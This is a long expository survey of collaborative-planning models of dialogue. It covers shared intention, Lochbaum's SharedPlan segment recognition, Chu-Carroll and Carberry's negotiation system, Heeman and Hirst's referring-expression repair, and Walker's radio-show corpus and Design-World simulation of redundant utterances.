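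Bratman separates shared intention from obligation. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks the two go together, and that someone acting jointly with another person can't properly leave without that person's agreement. Bratman replies that people who share an intention usually do owe each other something, but that this comes from the promises and assurances they have given. This seems right about people, since partners can say "no promises" and still set out together. Someone designing a computer assistant might still prefer Cohen and Levesque's rule, since an assistant that could silently abandon a task would be difficult to work with.

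### Conversations without a shared goal

Grosz and Sidner say that discourses are fundamentally examples of collaborative behaviour. Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides argued in 2013 that models relying on strong cooperation don't cover conversations in which the speakers' motives conflict, such as political debates and cross-examinations. One of their examples comes from the bankruptcy hearing of the film producer Samuel Bronston. A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. The answer was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account, which he didn't mention.

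The assumption Cohen's butcher makes, that people are trying to help each other, would be misleading here. On that assumption, Bronston's answer implies that he had no personal bank account. Bronston had a good reason to want the lawyer to think so, and he did not intend the lawyer's inquiry to succeed.

The planning theorists have two replies. One is to limit the theory's scope. Cohen and Perrault considered only conversations in which people cooperate on a task and the topic stays fixed, and Grosz and Sidner's rule for starting a SharedPlan applies only when the participants are cooperative. The limited theory is still useful for joint work, but it doesn't cover a hostile witness, so the theorists have to give up their claim about discourse in general.

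The other reply defends a weaker form of that claim. Grosz and Sidner distinguish collaborating on the subject of a conversation, such as lifting a piano, from collaborating on the conversation itself. Bronston didn't help the lawyer find his money, but he waited for his turn, used words the lawyer knew, and gave an answer that sounded relevant. Bratman similarly allows that chess players can cooperate in playing a game while each tries to win it. But Grosz and Sidner admit that they can't yet define collaboration on the conversation itself.

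This kind of collaboration explains why the lawyer understood Bronston's words, but not whether he was entitled to conclude that Bronston had never had an account. That depends on what a speaker is publicly answerable for, which Asher and Lascarides analyse and which accounts of common ground as commitment are also better suited to describe. The United States Supreme Court took a narrow view and overturned Bronston's perjury conviction, reasoning that his answer was literally true and that the lawyer should have asked again.

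Many conversations are only partly cooperative. When Ann and Ben haggle with the shopkeeper over the price of the couch, all three intend that there be a sale, and they may work out the delivery together in good faith. But Ann doesn't intend that the shopkeeper get the price he wants. A SharedPlan can represent the delivery, but not how the two sides arrive at a price.

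## How does a conversation build a shared plan?

A full SharedPlan requires many beliefs and intentions, which Ann and Ben would never list aloud to each other. They talk about the van, the study and the stairs, and by Friday they have a plan. Grosz and Sidner worked out how the parts of a conversation fit together before they defined the SharedPlan, and Lochbaum later combined the two theories.

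### Segments, purposes and focus

In 1986 Grosz and Sidner distinguished three structures in a discourse. The linguistic structure is the way utterances group into segments, some nested inside others. The intentional structure consists of the segments' purposes and the relations between them. A segment's purpose is the reason someone started it, and that person means the other participant to recognise it. The attentional state records the things and purposes in focus at a given moment, so the participants don't need to keep a complete history of what they have said.

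Grosz published a dialogue in 1974 in which an expert helps an apprentice repair an air compressor, but can only give instructions from another room. She asks him to replace the pump and the belt. He finds a belt, asks whether it is where it should be, and takes it off. Then she tells him to remove the pump. The talk about the belt is one segment and the talk about the pump is another, and both lie inside the larger conversation. The purpose of replacing the two parts dominates the purposes of the smaller segments, because removing each part helps to achieve it. Sometimes people must also achieve one purpose before another, a relation that Grosz and Sidner call satisfaction-precedence.

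Grosz and Sidner model focus as a stack, which works like a pile of papers. Starting a segment puts a new sheet on top that lists the segment's purpose and whatever comes into focus during it. Finishing the segment removes the sheet. While the sheet about the belt is on top, the apprentice can say "It's done" and mean that the belt is off. A new purpose can serve only a purpose whose sheet is still in the pile.

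### What the hearer does with each utterance

The 1986 theory didn't include a procedure for recognising purposes. Lochbaum supplies one by giving every segment its own SharedPlan. On her account, whoever starts a segment intends that the two people form a full SharedPlan for some action. One segment's purpose dominates another's when completing the other segment's plan would provide a belief or intention that the first segment's plan still needs.

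The hearer keeps a stack of the plans that are still incomplete. When the speaker says something with the content p, the hearer takes these steps:

1. He assumes they now mutually believe that the speaker believes p.
2. He works out how p relates to the plans on the stack.
   - **It may open a segment.** If the speaker seems to want a SharedPlan for a new action, he looks for a plan on the stack that the new one would help to complete, and decides whether he is willing to join in. If he finds no such plan, he treats the remark as an interruption.
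   - **It may complete the segment.** If the speaker seems to think the current plan is finished, he checks whether he also thinks that every necessary belief and intention is in place.
   - **Otherwise it continues the segment.** He assumes that the speaker thinks p is relevant to the current plan, and tries to work out how.
3. If he understands the contribution and agrees with it, he shows this, perhaps just by carrying on, and treats the result as mutually believed. If not, he objects or asks a question.

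Lochbaum applies the procedure to two people who look after a computer network. She calls them the network manager and the network presenter, and models the presenter's reasoning.

| What happens | Why | Plans still open |
|---|---|---|
| The manager says that node39, a machine on the network, seems to need maintenance. The presenter agrees. | She is proposing that they maintain it together. | maintaining node39 |
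| He asks how they should proceed. | They have no recipe in common, so he starts a detour to get one. | maintaining node39; finding a recipe |
| She says they first need to divert its traffic to another node. He says "Okay." | She has proposed a step, and he agrees that it belongs in the recipe. | the same |
| He adds that they can then replace node39 with a higher-capacity switch. She says "Right." | He has proposed another step, and she agrees. | the same |
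| He says "Okay good." | He thinks the recipe is complete, so he ends the detour and adds the recipe to the main plan. | maintaining node39 |
| She asks which nodes could take the traffic. | They can't divert the traffic without knowing where to send it, so she starts another detour. | maintaining node39; choosing a node |
| He puts up a diagram and suggests node41. She agrees. | They can now identify the node, so the detour is over. | maintaining node39 |
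| She asks him to divert the traffic, after which they can do the replacement. He says "Okay." | He takes on an intention to do one of the steps. | maintaining node39 |
| He changes the traffic patterns and says that he has done it. | They have carried out the first step. | maintaining node39 |

Both detours are about missing knowledge needed to maintain node39. They have to come in this order, because nobody would ask where to send the traffic before deciding to divert it. But the question about the node is separate from finding the recipe, since Ann can know that one way to move a couch is to borrow a van without having any particular van in mind.

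The purpose of a detour also determines what counts as a good answer. Suggesting "the node with the lightest traffic" would have helped only if the manager could tell which node it was. A lightly loaded node a long way from node39 might also have been a poor choice. The presenter can take this into account because the plan to maintain node39 is still on his stack while they discuss which node to use. Lochbaum also analyses a shorter dialogue about a compressor, in which an apprentice asks how to remove a flywheel and then, having found only one of its two screws, asks where the other is. She explains these questions in the same way. The apprentice first lacks a recipe, and then can't identify one of the things it involves.

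### Finding the action's place in the plan

A remark's contribution to a plan can be hard to identify when the speaker doesn't explain it. In Lochbaum's method, the hearer maintains a tree of actions, which Lochbaum calls a recipe graph, as a hypothesis about how everything the speaker has mentioned fits together. When the speaker mentions a new action, the hearer looks for a place for it in the current recipe and checks that the conditions on all the actions in the tree can hold at once. If either step fails, the hearer tries a different recipe. If no recipe works, the two people's beliefs differ and they need to talk further.

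One of her examples is a dialogue between a computer system and a user who is editing a diagram of concepts. The user asks to see the concept "employee", then says that she can't fit a new item below it and asks, "Can you move it up?" Suppose the system has guessed that she wants to delete something. The recipe for deleting has no step for fitting anything in, so the system drops that guess and tries the recipe for adding an item, which requires enough free space. The system can then explain her complaint as the start of a detour to make space and her request as a way to do so. A system that recognised the need for space but not its connection with the larger task might clear the screen, although the user needs to see "employee" to add something below it.

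Earlier programs could also link these remarks. In a model by Diane Litman and James Allen, the complaint corrects a plan, and the request fills in a detail of that correction. Lochbaum objects that the model connects each remark to the one before it but doesn't treat the detour as a unit with its own purpose.

Her method handles planning remarks about a single action, but not warnings or remarks that relate several actions to each other. It can recognise a new segment only if the speaker says at the start what they want to happen.

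### Agreement by default

Lochbaum's presenter never says he is able to divert traffic, and the manager never says she intends him to succeed, although a full SharedPlan requires both the ability and the intention. Grosz and Sidner explain that people can leave such things unsaid because both know they are building a SharedPlan. Each can infer the mutual beliefs the plan needs, unless there is evidence against them, and can expect the other to do the same.

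Default rules also describe how one person's wish leads the other to form an intention. The table gives two of Grosz and Sidner's rules and a third that Lochbaum developed from the first. Each rule holds only without evidence to the contrary.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Grosz and Sidner's rule for starting a plan | Ann and Ben mutually believe that Ann wants something, that they are cooperative, and that she is telling him she wants it | they mutually believe that she wants them to form a SharedPlan to achieve it |
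| Lochbaum's rule for recognising a segment's purpose | Ben believes that Ann has told him she wants an action to happen, and that she thinks the two of them can do it together | Ben believes that Ann intends them to form a full SharedPlan for it |
| Grosz and Sidner's rule for taking on a step | they have agreed to work towards a SharedPlan, Ann wants Ben to do something, and he believes that he can do it and that it would contribute | Ben intends to do it |

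The rule for starting a plan doesn't apply if Ann and Ben both believe that Ann can get what she wants by herself. For example, if Ann tells Ben that she would like a bath, she isn't normally proposing a joint plan.

Neither rule about Ann's proposal commits Ben to anything. He must also assent, though he can do so implicitly. Given such assent, the rule for taking on a step explains why the presenter intends to divert the traffic when the manager asks him to. Unlike the hearer in Cohen and Perrault's model of requests, the presenter must already share a goal with the manager and think that diverting the traffic would help achieve it.

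A speaker in Lochbaum's model treats silence in much the same way. Unless the hearer disagrees, the speaker assumes that they mutually believe what he has told her. After "Okay good", for example, the presenter assumes they agree on the recipe because the manager doesn't object. Her next question supports his assumption, since she wouldn't ask where to send the traffic if she had doubts about diverting it.

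Walker has criticised this kind of default agreement, and it is risky because Lochbaum's procedure updates only one participant's beliefs about the plan. If the manager had been reading her email when the presenter said "Okay good", he would still have recorded the recipe as one they both believed in.

### When the hearer disagrees

Lochbaum's procedure lets the hearer object. When her program can't find a place for an action, it reports the recipe it was trying to use and the reason for the failure. She leaves the negotiation that might follow to later research.

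Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, model this negotiation for a computer system that advises a user, such as a student choosing courses. They describe collaborative planning as a cycle in which one party proposes actions and beliefs and the other evaluates them, proposing a modification if they are unacceptable. The first party then evaluates the modification, which can start another cycle within the first. An earlier study of library enquiries had found that disputes never went beyond the initial conflict and its immediate resolution. Chu-Carroll and Carberry found longer disputes in transcripts of consultations in other fields, so their model had to allow more than one round of objection and reply.

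The system stores each belief with a strength of warranted, strong or weak. When the user makes a claim and gives a reason, the system evaluates the reason before the claim. A piece of evidence consists of a belief and a link from that belief to the claim, and it is only as strong as the weaker of the two. If the evidence on one side is much stronger, the system accepts or rejects the claim. If the two sides are close, it shares information with the user before deciding.

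In their example, the system has said that it thinks Dr Smith is teaching AI next semester. The user replies that he isn't, because he is going on sabbatical next year. The system deals with this as follows:

1. **The reason.** It has a warranted belief that Smith has postponed his sabbatical until 1997. It also has a strong belief that he won't be visiting IBM next year, which counts against a sabbatical, perhaps because he has said he would spend it only there. It rejects the reason.
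2. **The link.** It agrees that somebody on sabbatical wouldn't be teaching.
3. **The claim.** It already believed that Smith was teaching AI, and it has rejected the user's only reason for thinking otherwise. It rejects the claim too.
4. **What to dispute.** It could argue about the teaching or about the sabbatical. It predicts that refuting the sabbatical would be enough to change the user's mind about the teaching, so it chooses the sabbatical, which the user has just raised.
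5. **How to argue.** The user stated the sabbatical as a fact, so the system predicts that a bare contradiction won't convince them. Either piece of evidence would be enough, and it chooses the postponement, because it is more confident of that.

The system then tells the user that Smith isn't going on sabbatical next year, because he has postponed it until 1997. If the user agrees, the system can change the original proposal; otherwise, the user can propose a change to the correction. If its evidence had been equally strong on both points, the system would have preferred whatever was new to the user, and then the shortest argument.

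Unlike Ann and Ben haggling with the shopkeeper, these negotiators are honest, hold nothing back for later use, and change their minds when the other person makes a convincing case. They argue only when it matters to the task. For example, if the system agrees with a claim, it doesn't dispute the user's reason for it.

This saves time but can leave the user mistaken about what is common ground. Suppose the system knows that Smith isn't teaching AI because a colleague has taken over the course. It will agree that he isn't teaching it and say nothing about the sabbatical. If the user treats silence as agreement, as Lochbaum's speakers do, they will think it is common ground that Smith is away, and may not ask him to supervise a project.

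### Agreeing on a description

The same process can happen on a much smaller scale when two people try to settle which thing one of them is talking about. Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, turned Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's findings about the figure-matching task into a program. They treat a description as a plan for getting the hearer to know which object the speaker means, with the parts of the description as its steps. The noun leaves a set of candidates, and each further detail removes some until one is left.

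The hearer judges the description by looking for something that fits it:

- If exactly one object fits, he accepts it.
- If nothing fits, he rejects it and indicates the part that caused the trouble.
- If several objects fit, he postpones his judgment.

After a rejection or a postponement, either person can repair the description by replacing part of it or adding detail. In Heeman and Hirst's example, the system plays a hearer who thinks two things in the room are weird, a fern in the corner and an antenna on the television.

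| What happens | Current description | Objects that fit, according to the system |
|---|---|---|
| The user refers to "the weird creature". | the weird creature | the fern and the antenna |
| The system postpones its judgment, guesses the fern and asks, "In the corner?" | the weird creature in the corner | the fern |
| The user says, "No, on the television." | the weird creature on the television | the antenna |
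| The system says, "Okay." | the same | the antenna |

The system chooses the fern arbitrarily, and the user knows at once that the new description is wrong. It still becomes the current description because the user has understood it and both need it to continue. The "No" applies to "in the corner", and "on the television" replaces that part. Heeman and Hirst therefore keep the current plan in the common ground throughout, even when it can't succeed.

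Their partners also accept each other's judgments more readily than Chu-Carroll and Carberry's do. If one finds a fault in the description, the other must agree, even if they had thought it adequate. This rule makes sense for descriptions because each person is the authority on part of the question. Only the hearer knows whether he has found an object that fits, and only the speaker knows which object she meant. It would be a bad rule for an argument about Dr Smith, whose plans don't depend on what the user thinks.

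Heeman and Hirst's program covers only objects that both people already know. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) describes a companion model for situations such as giving directions, where the hearer may never have seen the object.

### What each model puts in the common ground

The three models differ mainly in what happens to a proposal that the hearer has understood but not yet agreed to.

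| Model | When the hearer has understood a proposal | When the hearer agrees | When the hearer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lochbaum | They mutually believe that the speaker believes it. | It becomes part of the partial SharedPlan. | It stays out of the plan, and they need to talk further. |
| Chu-Carroll and Carberry | It is a belief that the speaker is trying to make mutual, along with the reasons for it. | It becomes part of the shared plan. | They change it only once both find it unacceptable. |
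| Heeman and Hirst | It becomes the current plan, or a change to it. | They mutually believe that the plan works. | They mutually believe that a particular part of it is faulty. |

Heeman and Hirst criticise Grosz and Sidner's early definition of SharedPlans, under which an action belongs to a partial SharedPlan only if both people believe that it contributes to the goal. The plan therefore can't include a suggestion that the hearer has understood but doesn't agree with, or a guess like "in the corner". Lochbaum's model answers part of this criticism, because the hearer records what the speaker believes before deciding whether to agree. But that record is separate from the plan, and the rules for repairing a plan would need to use it.

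A conversation at a Toronto train station illustrates the advantage of a single current plan. A passenger asked about the 8:50 to Montreal, the clerk answered "Gate 7", and the passenger asked, "Where is it?" In Litman and Allen's model, the gate belongs only to the clerk's clarification, so the program has to interpret the question as a request to clarify that answer. Heeman and Hirst would add the gate to the plan for the journey once the passenger understood the answer. The question is then a request for the next detail of that plan, which seems closer to what the passenger was doing. Plans for larger tasks may still need a separate place for proposals, as in Traum's work, because people can discuss a suggestion for a long time without committing to it.

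Lochbaum implemented her theory in a working system. Charles Rich and Sidner used her model for the software agents in their Collagen project, with an artificial language in place of English. Heeman and Hirst wrote their program in Prolog. Its input and output are symbols for the parts of a description, so it would need other software to handle sentences. Chu-Carroll and Carberry describe their algorithm and work through the Dr Smith example.

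None of these papers reports a trial with people. Lochbaum's main evidence is that her theory meets the requirements of Grosz and Sidner's 1986 theory and gives better analyses of published dialogues than its rivals. This shows that the procedure can interpret a conversation when it has suitable recipes, but not how often it would misinterpret conversations its designer hadn't studied.

Heeman and Hirst suggest a harder test for later programs. They had simplified their example from a conversation in a collection of recorded British speech. In the original, when the hearer asked "In the corner?", the speaker made a noise that meant yes. The hearer said it was just a fern. The speaker, who had meant the television aerial, replied, "No, the one to the left of it." The two had agreed on a description that fitted the wrong object, and found out only because the hearer said what he thought it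 was.

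## Why do speakers say what is already common ground?

When the hearer remarked that it was just a fern, as far as he knew the speaker could see that for herself. Under a common rule of conversation, he shouldn't have said it, yet his remark revealed their mistake. People often say things that seem unnecessary, and in the early 1990s Marilyn Walker collected examples and built a simulation to find out what speakers gain by doing so.

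One rule of conversation is that speakers shouldn't tell hearers what they already know or can infer. Many people read it into Grice's advice not to make a contribution more informative than the conversation requires, and Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, also finds it in Stalnaker's principle of non-triviality. Designers of planning programs made it a condition on when a program should inform someone of something. Walker's doctoral thesis, *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*, argues that redundant utterances therefore look paradoxical, because the speaker seems to have already achieved their effects.

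Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to put a green chair in the study, and Ann wants to add the green couch because the two would match. She could just say, "Let's put the green couch in the study." She could also first remind Ben about the chair, or point out that they would have a matching pair. If Ben knows about the chair and likes things to match, the rule against saying what is already common ground allows only the bare proposal. Walker argues that this restriction makes sense only under four assumptions.

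| Assumption | What it means for Ann and Ben |
|---|---|
| Unlimited working memory | Ben has everything he knows in mind whenever he needs it. |
| Perfect inference | Ben draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows. |
| Fewest utterances | Talking is the only effort that the two of them need to save. |
| Automatic agreement | Ben believes whatever Ann asserts and goes along with whatever she proposes. |

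None of these is true of people. If Ben has forgotten the chair, a reminder might save him some thought or lead him to a better decision.

### Five hours of financial advice

Walker looked for redundant utterances in 55 conversations from five hours of a live Philadelphia radio show, on which a host advised callers about money. Each conversation ran from 23 to 100 turns. She counted an utterance as redundant if an earlier one in the same conversation had entailed, presupposed or implied what it expressed. About 12% of the utterances were redundant. This definition assumes that listeners draw every inference and accept whatever they are told, so an utterance it counts as redundant may still be useful to a real listener.

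Walker examined 171 redundant utterances from 24 of the conversations more closely. Speakers repeated the other person in 52% of them and themselves in the rest. In 35%, the speaker returned to something said much earlier, and 32% drew on more than one earlier utterance.

Some of these utterances might be disguised questions, which would make them less puzzling, but only 28 of the 171 had the rising intonation of a question. Listeners confirmed 50 of them, with words such as "right" or "yup", and never denied one. Walker thinks it would be odd to ask a question that only ever has one answer. That isn't quite conclusive, because someone checking what they are fairly sure they heard will nearly always get a yes.

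Another possibility is that people on the radio repeat things to fill silences. Walker replies that redundant utterances also occur in conversations off the air, and that they don't tend to come with the pauses and "uhhh"s of someone who can't think what to say. She suggests that a better test would be to check whether people mostly repeat information that matters to the caller's final plan, but she leaves this for later work.

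### Showing one's attitude

Walker sorts redundant utterances into three kinds by what they do. Some show the speaker's attitude to what the other person has just said. For example, a caller asked Harry how she and her husband could divide their retirement savings. He told her they could move the money around, and added, "Without penalty." She repeated "Without penalty" with the falling tone of a statement, and Harry said "Right."

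Under the INFORM operator of early planning programs, or under later default rules, the caller would have believed Harry anyway, so she has no reason to speak. Clark and Schaefer would treat her words as evidence that she understands, but Walker thinks they also show, indirectly, that she agrees.

In her own account, mutual beliefs vary in strength with the evidence for them. From weakest to strongest, that evidence can be a hypothesis, a default, an inference, something a person has said, or something both people can perceive. When Harry says something, he can only suppose that the caller was paying attention, heard the words and took them to mean what he meant. His belief that she has understood is only as strong as the weakest of these suppositions.

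| What the hearer does next | What it gives spoken evidence of |
|---|---|
| says "uh huh" | attention |
| repeats the words | attention and hearing |
| paraphrases them | attention, hearing and the meaning |
| states a conclusion from them | all of these, and that the conclusion follows |

A caller named Ray asked whether his mother's income prevented him from claiming her as a dependant on his tax return. "Yes it does," said Harry, and Ray said, "It does." Ray's repetition is evidence that he heard the answer, but that he understood what Harry meant is still only a default assumption. In another conversation, Harry asked whether there were any other children besides the caller's wife. The caller said no, and Harry replied, "Your wife is an only child." This paraphrase shows what Harry took the answer to mean, so the belief that he understood no longer rests on a default.

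Callers don't comment on everything they hear, so Harry often has to infer agreement from silence. Walker justifies this inference with the collaborative principle, which requires anyone who notices that the two people's beliefs differ to give evidence of it as soon as possible. If the caller carries on without objecting, Harry can assume that she agrees unless later evidence shows otherwise.

Harry's callers often objected at once. He advised one of them, Ruth, to put 15 thousand dollars into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, a fixed-term deposit. She checked that he meant all 15, and when he said yes, she replied, "Gee. Not at my age." Objecting early saves work. If Ben doubts that the couch will fit but says nothing until Friday, he and Ann will have to undo everything they have since agreed about the van and the study.

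The principle lets hearers make up their own minds, whereas earlier models treated agreement as part of being cooperative. It seems more reliable as a norm than as a description, since people sometimes hide a doubt out of politeness. It also covers only differences that somebody has noticed, so it doesn't apply to Ann and Ben's two couches.

### Stating a consequence

Other redundant utterances spell out what follows from what people have said. A caller called Joe asked about individual retirement accounts, a tax-sheltered form of saving. Harry told him that these had been available only to people who weren't in a pension scheme. When Joe said that his company had one, Harry said, "Then you're not eligible for eighty one." Joe could have worked this out, but listeners have little time to do so while they are following speech. (Harry's stress on "eighty one" also hinted that another year was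 different, and Joe replied that he was eligible for 82. So the remark wasn't entirely redundant.)

Speakers can also state something the listener could work out because it supports their advice. A caller named Jane had to choose between a lump sum of around $17,000 and an annuity of $125.45 a month. Harry told her to take the lump sum, then said that she was "only getting 1500 a year". She could have worked this out herself, since 12 payments of $125.45 come to $1,505.40. He then said that she could easily earn 10% on the lump sum, which is about $1,700 a year. Hearing the annuity's yearly total let her compare the two amounts and see why his advice made sense.

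### Directing attention

Walker's third kind brings a known fact back to mind. In her example, two people are walking to work and one says, "Let's walk along Walnut St. It's shorter." The other already knows it's shorter, but Walker suggests that the speaker is giving him the warrant, or reason for adopting the proposal, when he needs it to decide whether to agree. In her terms, the speaker makes the warrant salient, meaning available in the hearer's limited working memory.

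Harry did this over a longer stretch. He told a caller that he would like her to spread her money around, on the understanding that she had put it all into six-month certificates. After 14 utterances about retirement, he repeated both his advice and the fact that the certificates were all for six months, and added that he didn't like putting all his eggs in one basket. To follow his reasoning, she had to see that the six-month certificates were the basket, which is harder if she last thought about them 14 utterances ago.

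Walker hypothesized that people in conversation draw inferences only from what is salient. She tested this by comparing redundant utterances that state a conclusion with those that paraphrase a single earlier utterance. She counted the earlier material as salient if it came within the last two turns.

| | Earlier material salient | Earlier material not salient |
|---|---|---|
| States a conclusion | 24 | 8 |
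| Paraphrases | 43 | 39 |

The material was salient for 75% of the conclusions but only 52% of the paraphrases, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05). This fits the hypothesis, since people can paraphrase an old remark without combining it with anything. But the difference could also arise because a conclusion is usually most relevant as soon as its premises come up, however good the speakers' memories are. Researchers can't separate these explanations using recordings, because they can't vary the speakers' memory capacity.

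### Two agents furnish a house

Walker therefore built a simulation, Design-World, in which two software agents agree on furniture for a study and a living room. Each agent has 12 items, and a complete plan puts four items in each room. Each item has a colour and is worth between 10 and 56 points. Both agents know every item's value from the start, so any mention of a value is redundant.

The agents speak an artificial language, which the program translates into English. In one dialogue, Bill proposes the green rug for the study. Kim then proposes the green lamp, which implies that she has accepted the rug. Bill proposes the green couch, and Kim asks for the purple one instead. Bill tells her that the green couch is worth 56 and would be better. Each agent considers which items it could use, picks the best it can think of, and accepts a proposal unless it knows of something better.

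An agent can use only what it finds in memory. Walker borrowed the memory model from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. It is a 16 × 16 × 16 grid (4,096 cells) with a pointer that moves in short random steps. The agent stores each new proposition in the pointer's current cell. To recall something, it searches outward from the pointer up to a fixed number of steps. A search radius of 3 covers 63 cells, and a radius of 7 covers 575. Recent propositions tend to be near the pointer, and an agent stores a proposition again each time it meets it, so recent and frequent items are the easiest to find.

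Walker compared agents with low memory (radius 3 or 4), medium memory (6 or 7) and high memory (11 or 16), for which almost everything is salient. Landauer had found that a radius of 7 matched how well people remember whether a word was on a list, so Walker assumed that human memory lies somewhere in the middle.

The limit leads to two kinds of mistake. An agent that can't recall what the items are worth may accept a poor one, and if it can think of only one option, it accepts that option without considering its value. An agent can also forget that it has already used an item. If both agents forget, the plan will contain a step that neither can carry out, such as putting the same rug in both rooms.

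The task comes in four versions, which differ in how Walker scores the plan.

| Task | How the plan scores |
|---|---|
| Standard | It gets the points of every workable step. Impossible steps simply don't count. |
| Agreed reasons | The agents do well only if they also share the same reasons for each step. |
| Matching pairs | Only pairs of the same colour count, with a 50-point bonus for each, and only if both agents have noticed the match. In one variant the pair must share a room, and in the other it must not. |
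| No mistakes | One impossible step makes the whole plan worthless. |

The agreed-reasons task covers cases where a shared decision isn't enough. A union and a company may agree on a shorter working week, the union because its members can earn more overtime and the company because it will pay less for insurance. If insurance prices change, the company may want to drop the agreement while the union doesn't. Partners with the same reasons are more likely to change their minds together.

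Walker also gave the agents four ways of speaking.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare proposals | "Then, let's put the green rug in the study." |
| Stating reasons | "Putting in the green rug is worth 56", followed by the proposal |
| Reminding | "We agreed to put the purple couch in the study", followed by a proposal to put the purple rug in the living room |
| Stating consequences | "So, we've agreed to put the green rug in the study. And we no longer have green rug." |

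The agents use the reminders only in the matching-pairs task. An agent mentions the couch and leaves its partner to notice that the couch matches the rug.

### Scoring a conversation

Longer conversations take more effort, so Walker subtracts the work of both agents from the quality of their plan:

performance = quality of the plan − (message cost × messages + inference cost × inferences + search cost × memory searches)

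One of Walker's example plans is worth 434 points. To illustrate the formula, suppose the agents reach it with eight proposals without reasons, each of which the partner accepts by moving on. Suppose also that giving reasons doubles the number of messages but halves the number of memory searches, since nobody has to look up the values. The 434 points and the costs are Walker's, but the message and search counts are invented.

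| | Bare proposals | Stating reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8 | 16 |
| Inferences | 20 | 20 |
| Memory searches | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Score if all work is free | 434 | 434 |
| Score if a message costs 1, an inference 1 and a search 0.01 | 434 − (8 + 20 + 120) = 286 | 434 − (16 + 20 + 60) = 338 |
| Score if a message costs 10 and the rest is free | 434 − 80 = 354 | 434 − 160 = 274 |

Whether the same eight reasons are worth giving depends on what the agents find difficult. When each message deducts 10 points, the reasons must improve the plan by more than 80 points to be worthwhile. Following the rule against redundancy is equivalent to counting only the deduction and assuming that the plan will be the same with or without the reasons.

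### When redundancy helped

Chance affects what the agents remember, so Walker ran 200 dialogues for each strategy in each memory range. Each row below compares a redundant strategy with bare proposals. The number in brackets is a test statistic, and anything under 3.88 counts as no reliable difference.

| Strategy and task | Costs | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
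| Reasons, standard task | none | no difference (0.29) | no difference (2.79) | no difference (0.39) |
| Reasons, standard task | searching memory dominates | no difference (0.27) | helps (86.43) | no difference (2.07) |
| Reasons, standard task | messages cost 10 | harms (7.69) | no difference (0.12) | harms (39.65) |
| Reasons, agreed-reasons task | none | helps (260.6) | helps (195.5) | helps (4.48) |
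| Reasons, agreed-reasons task | messages cost 10 | helps (246.4) | helps (242.7) | harms (7.56) |
| Reminders, pairs in one room | none | helps (4.47) | no difference | no difference |
| Reminders, pairs across rooms | none | helps (21.94) | helps (7.71) | helps (38.85) |
| Reminders, pairs across rooms | messages cost 10 | helps (19.10) | helps (3.94) | helps (10.46) |
| Consequences, standard task | none | harms (8.70) | no difference (0.44) | helps (171.71) |
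| Consequences, no-mistakes task | none | no difference (3.64) | helps (26.62) | helps (267.72) |

Walker expected redundancy to help low-memory agents most, but in the standard task it didn't help them at all. She attributes this to the room each message takes up in a small memory. A reminder of what the green rug is worth can push out the fact that the agent also owns a lamp. For an agent with very little memory, thinking of something to propose matters more than choosing the best item. Stating consequences harmed low-memory agents in the same way.

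In the agreed-reasons task, low- and middle-memory agents gained from stating reasons even when each extra message took 10 points off their score. This benefit is partly built into the task, which penalises agents for accepting an option without recalling what it is worth, as forgetful agents do when they can think of only one. The result shows that repeating a known reason can be worth the effort when partners must share it, but it doesn't show how often people are in that position.

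Walker expected the reminders to help forgetful agents find the matching item, especially when the agents had furnished the other room some time ago, and they did. More surprisingly, the reminders also helped high-memory agents, who could find the item by themselves. An agent that can recall everything can also see several possible matches, and may choose a different one from its partner. The reminder directs both of them to the same pair. Redundancy can therefore help even when nobody has forgotten anything, because a listener with a perfect memory could still wonder which of many known facts the speaker has in mind.

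Stating consequences helped high-memory agents for a different reason. Design-World agents never erase a belief, so old beliefs remain in memory alongside newer ones that contradict them. An agent that can search its whole memory will find its old belief that it owns the green rug, perhaps stored several times. Hearing "we no longer have green rug" strengthens the newer belief that the rug is gone. Walker isn't sure that people work this way, but she gives her own example of believing that there are eggs in her refrigerator when she used them the evening before.

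In her summary, she says that stating consequences helps agents in all three memory ranges in the no-mistakes task. But in her results section, she reports no reliable difference for low-memory agents, since 3.64 falls just short of 3.88. The results section should take precedence because it gives the test.

An earlier version of the experiment may explain the slip. In *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*, Walker (1994) ran 100 dialogues for each setting and assigned a small penalty to every kind of work. Stating consequences did help in the no-mistakes task at radii from 3 to 6, a range that includes her low-memory agents.

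The two studies differ in their statistical tests as well as their costs. In the 1994 study, stating reasons helped in the standard task at every radius from 3 upwards. With the same costs, the later study found no difference for low-memory agents, whose radius was 3 or 4. The 1994 test compares the whole spread of scores, whereas the later one compares averages. Results close to the threshold therefore depend on the choice of test and are weak evidence. The large values in the table are much stronger evidence, although they indicate how reliable a difference is rather than its size in points.

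### From agents to people

The Design-World simulation gives a good reason to reject the argument that efficient partners will avoid redundancy. Its agents aim only for a good plan with little effort, and in several settings they do better by telling each other what they both already know. *Discourse and Deliberation*, another paper on the same simulation, concludes that whether a strategy is cooperative depends on the partners, task and situation.

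Harry may not have repeated himself for these reasons. His callers had a real tax return to worry about, and their memories may not work like Landauer's grid model, which he tested on lists of words. Walker argues that her conclusions should carry over, because any task can be described by how well it tolerates mistakes, how much it depends on shared beliefs and how difficult its inferences are. But she didn't measure these features in the radio conversations, so she couldn't check whether Harry and his callers repeated more when more depended on it. The habit of repeating a number back to directory enquiries does fit her conclusions, since a telephone number, like a plan in the no-mistakes task, is useless if any part of it is wrong.

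The agents are also much less selective than people. An agent that states reasons does so with every proposal, always assuming that its partner does not have the reason in mind. A person would mention only once that Walnut Street is shorter. Walker and Pamela Jordan later gave agents a running estimate of what their partner had in mind, so the agents could decide when a reminder was worth giving.

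The two agents in each of Walker's main experiments also have equally good memories, which is rarely true of a financial adviser and a caller. In a pilot study, she had agents list all the options they knew before furnishing each room. This didn't help two equally forgetful agents, but it seemed to help when only one was forgetful, because that agent could tell its partner important facts before forgetting them.

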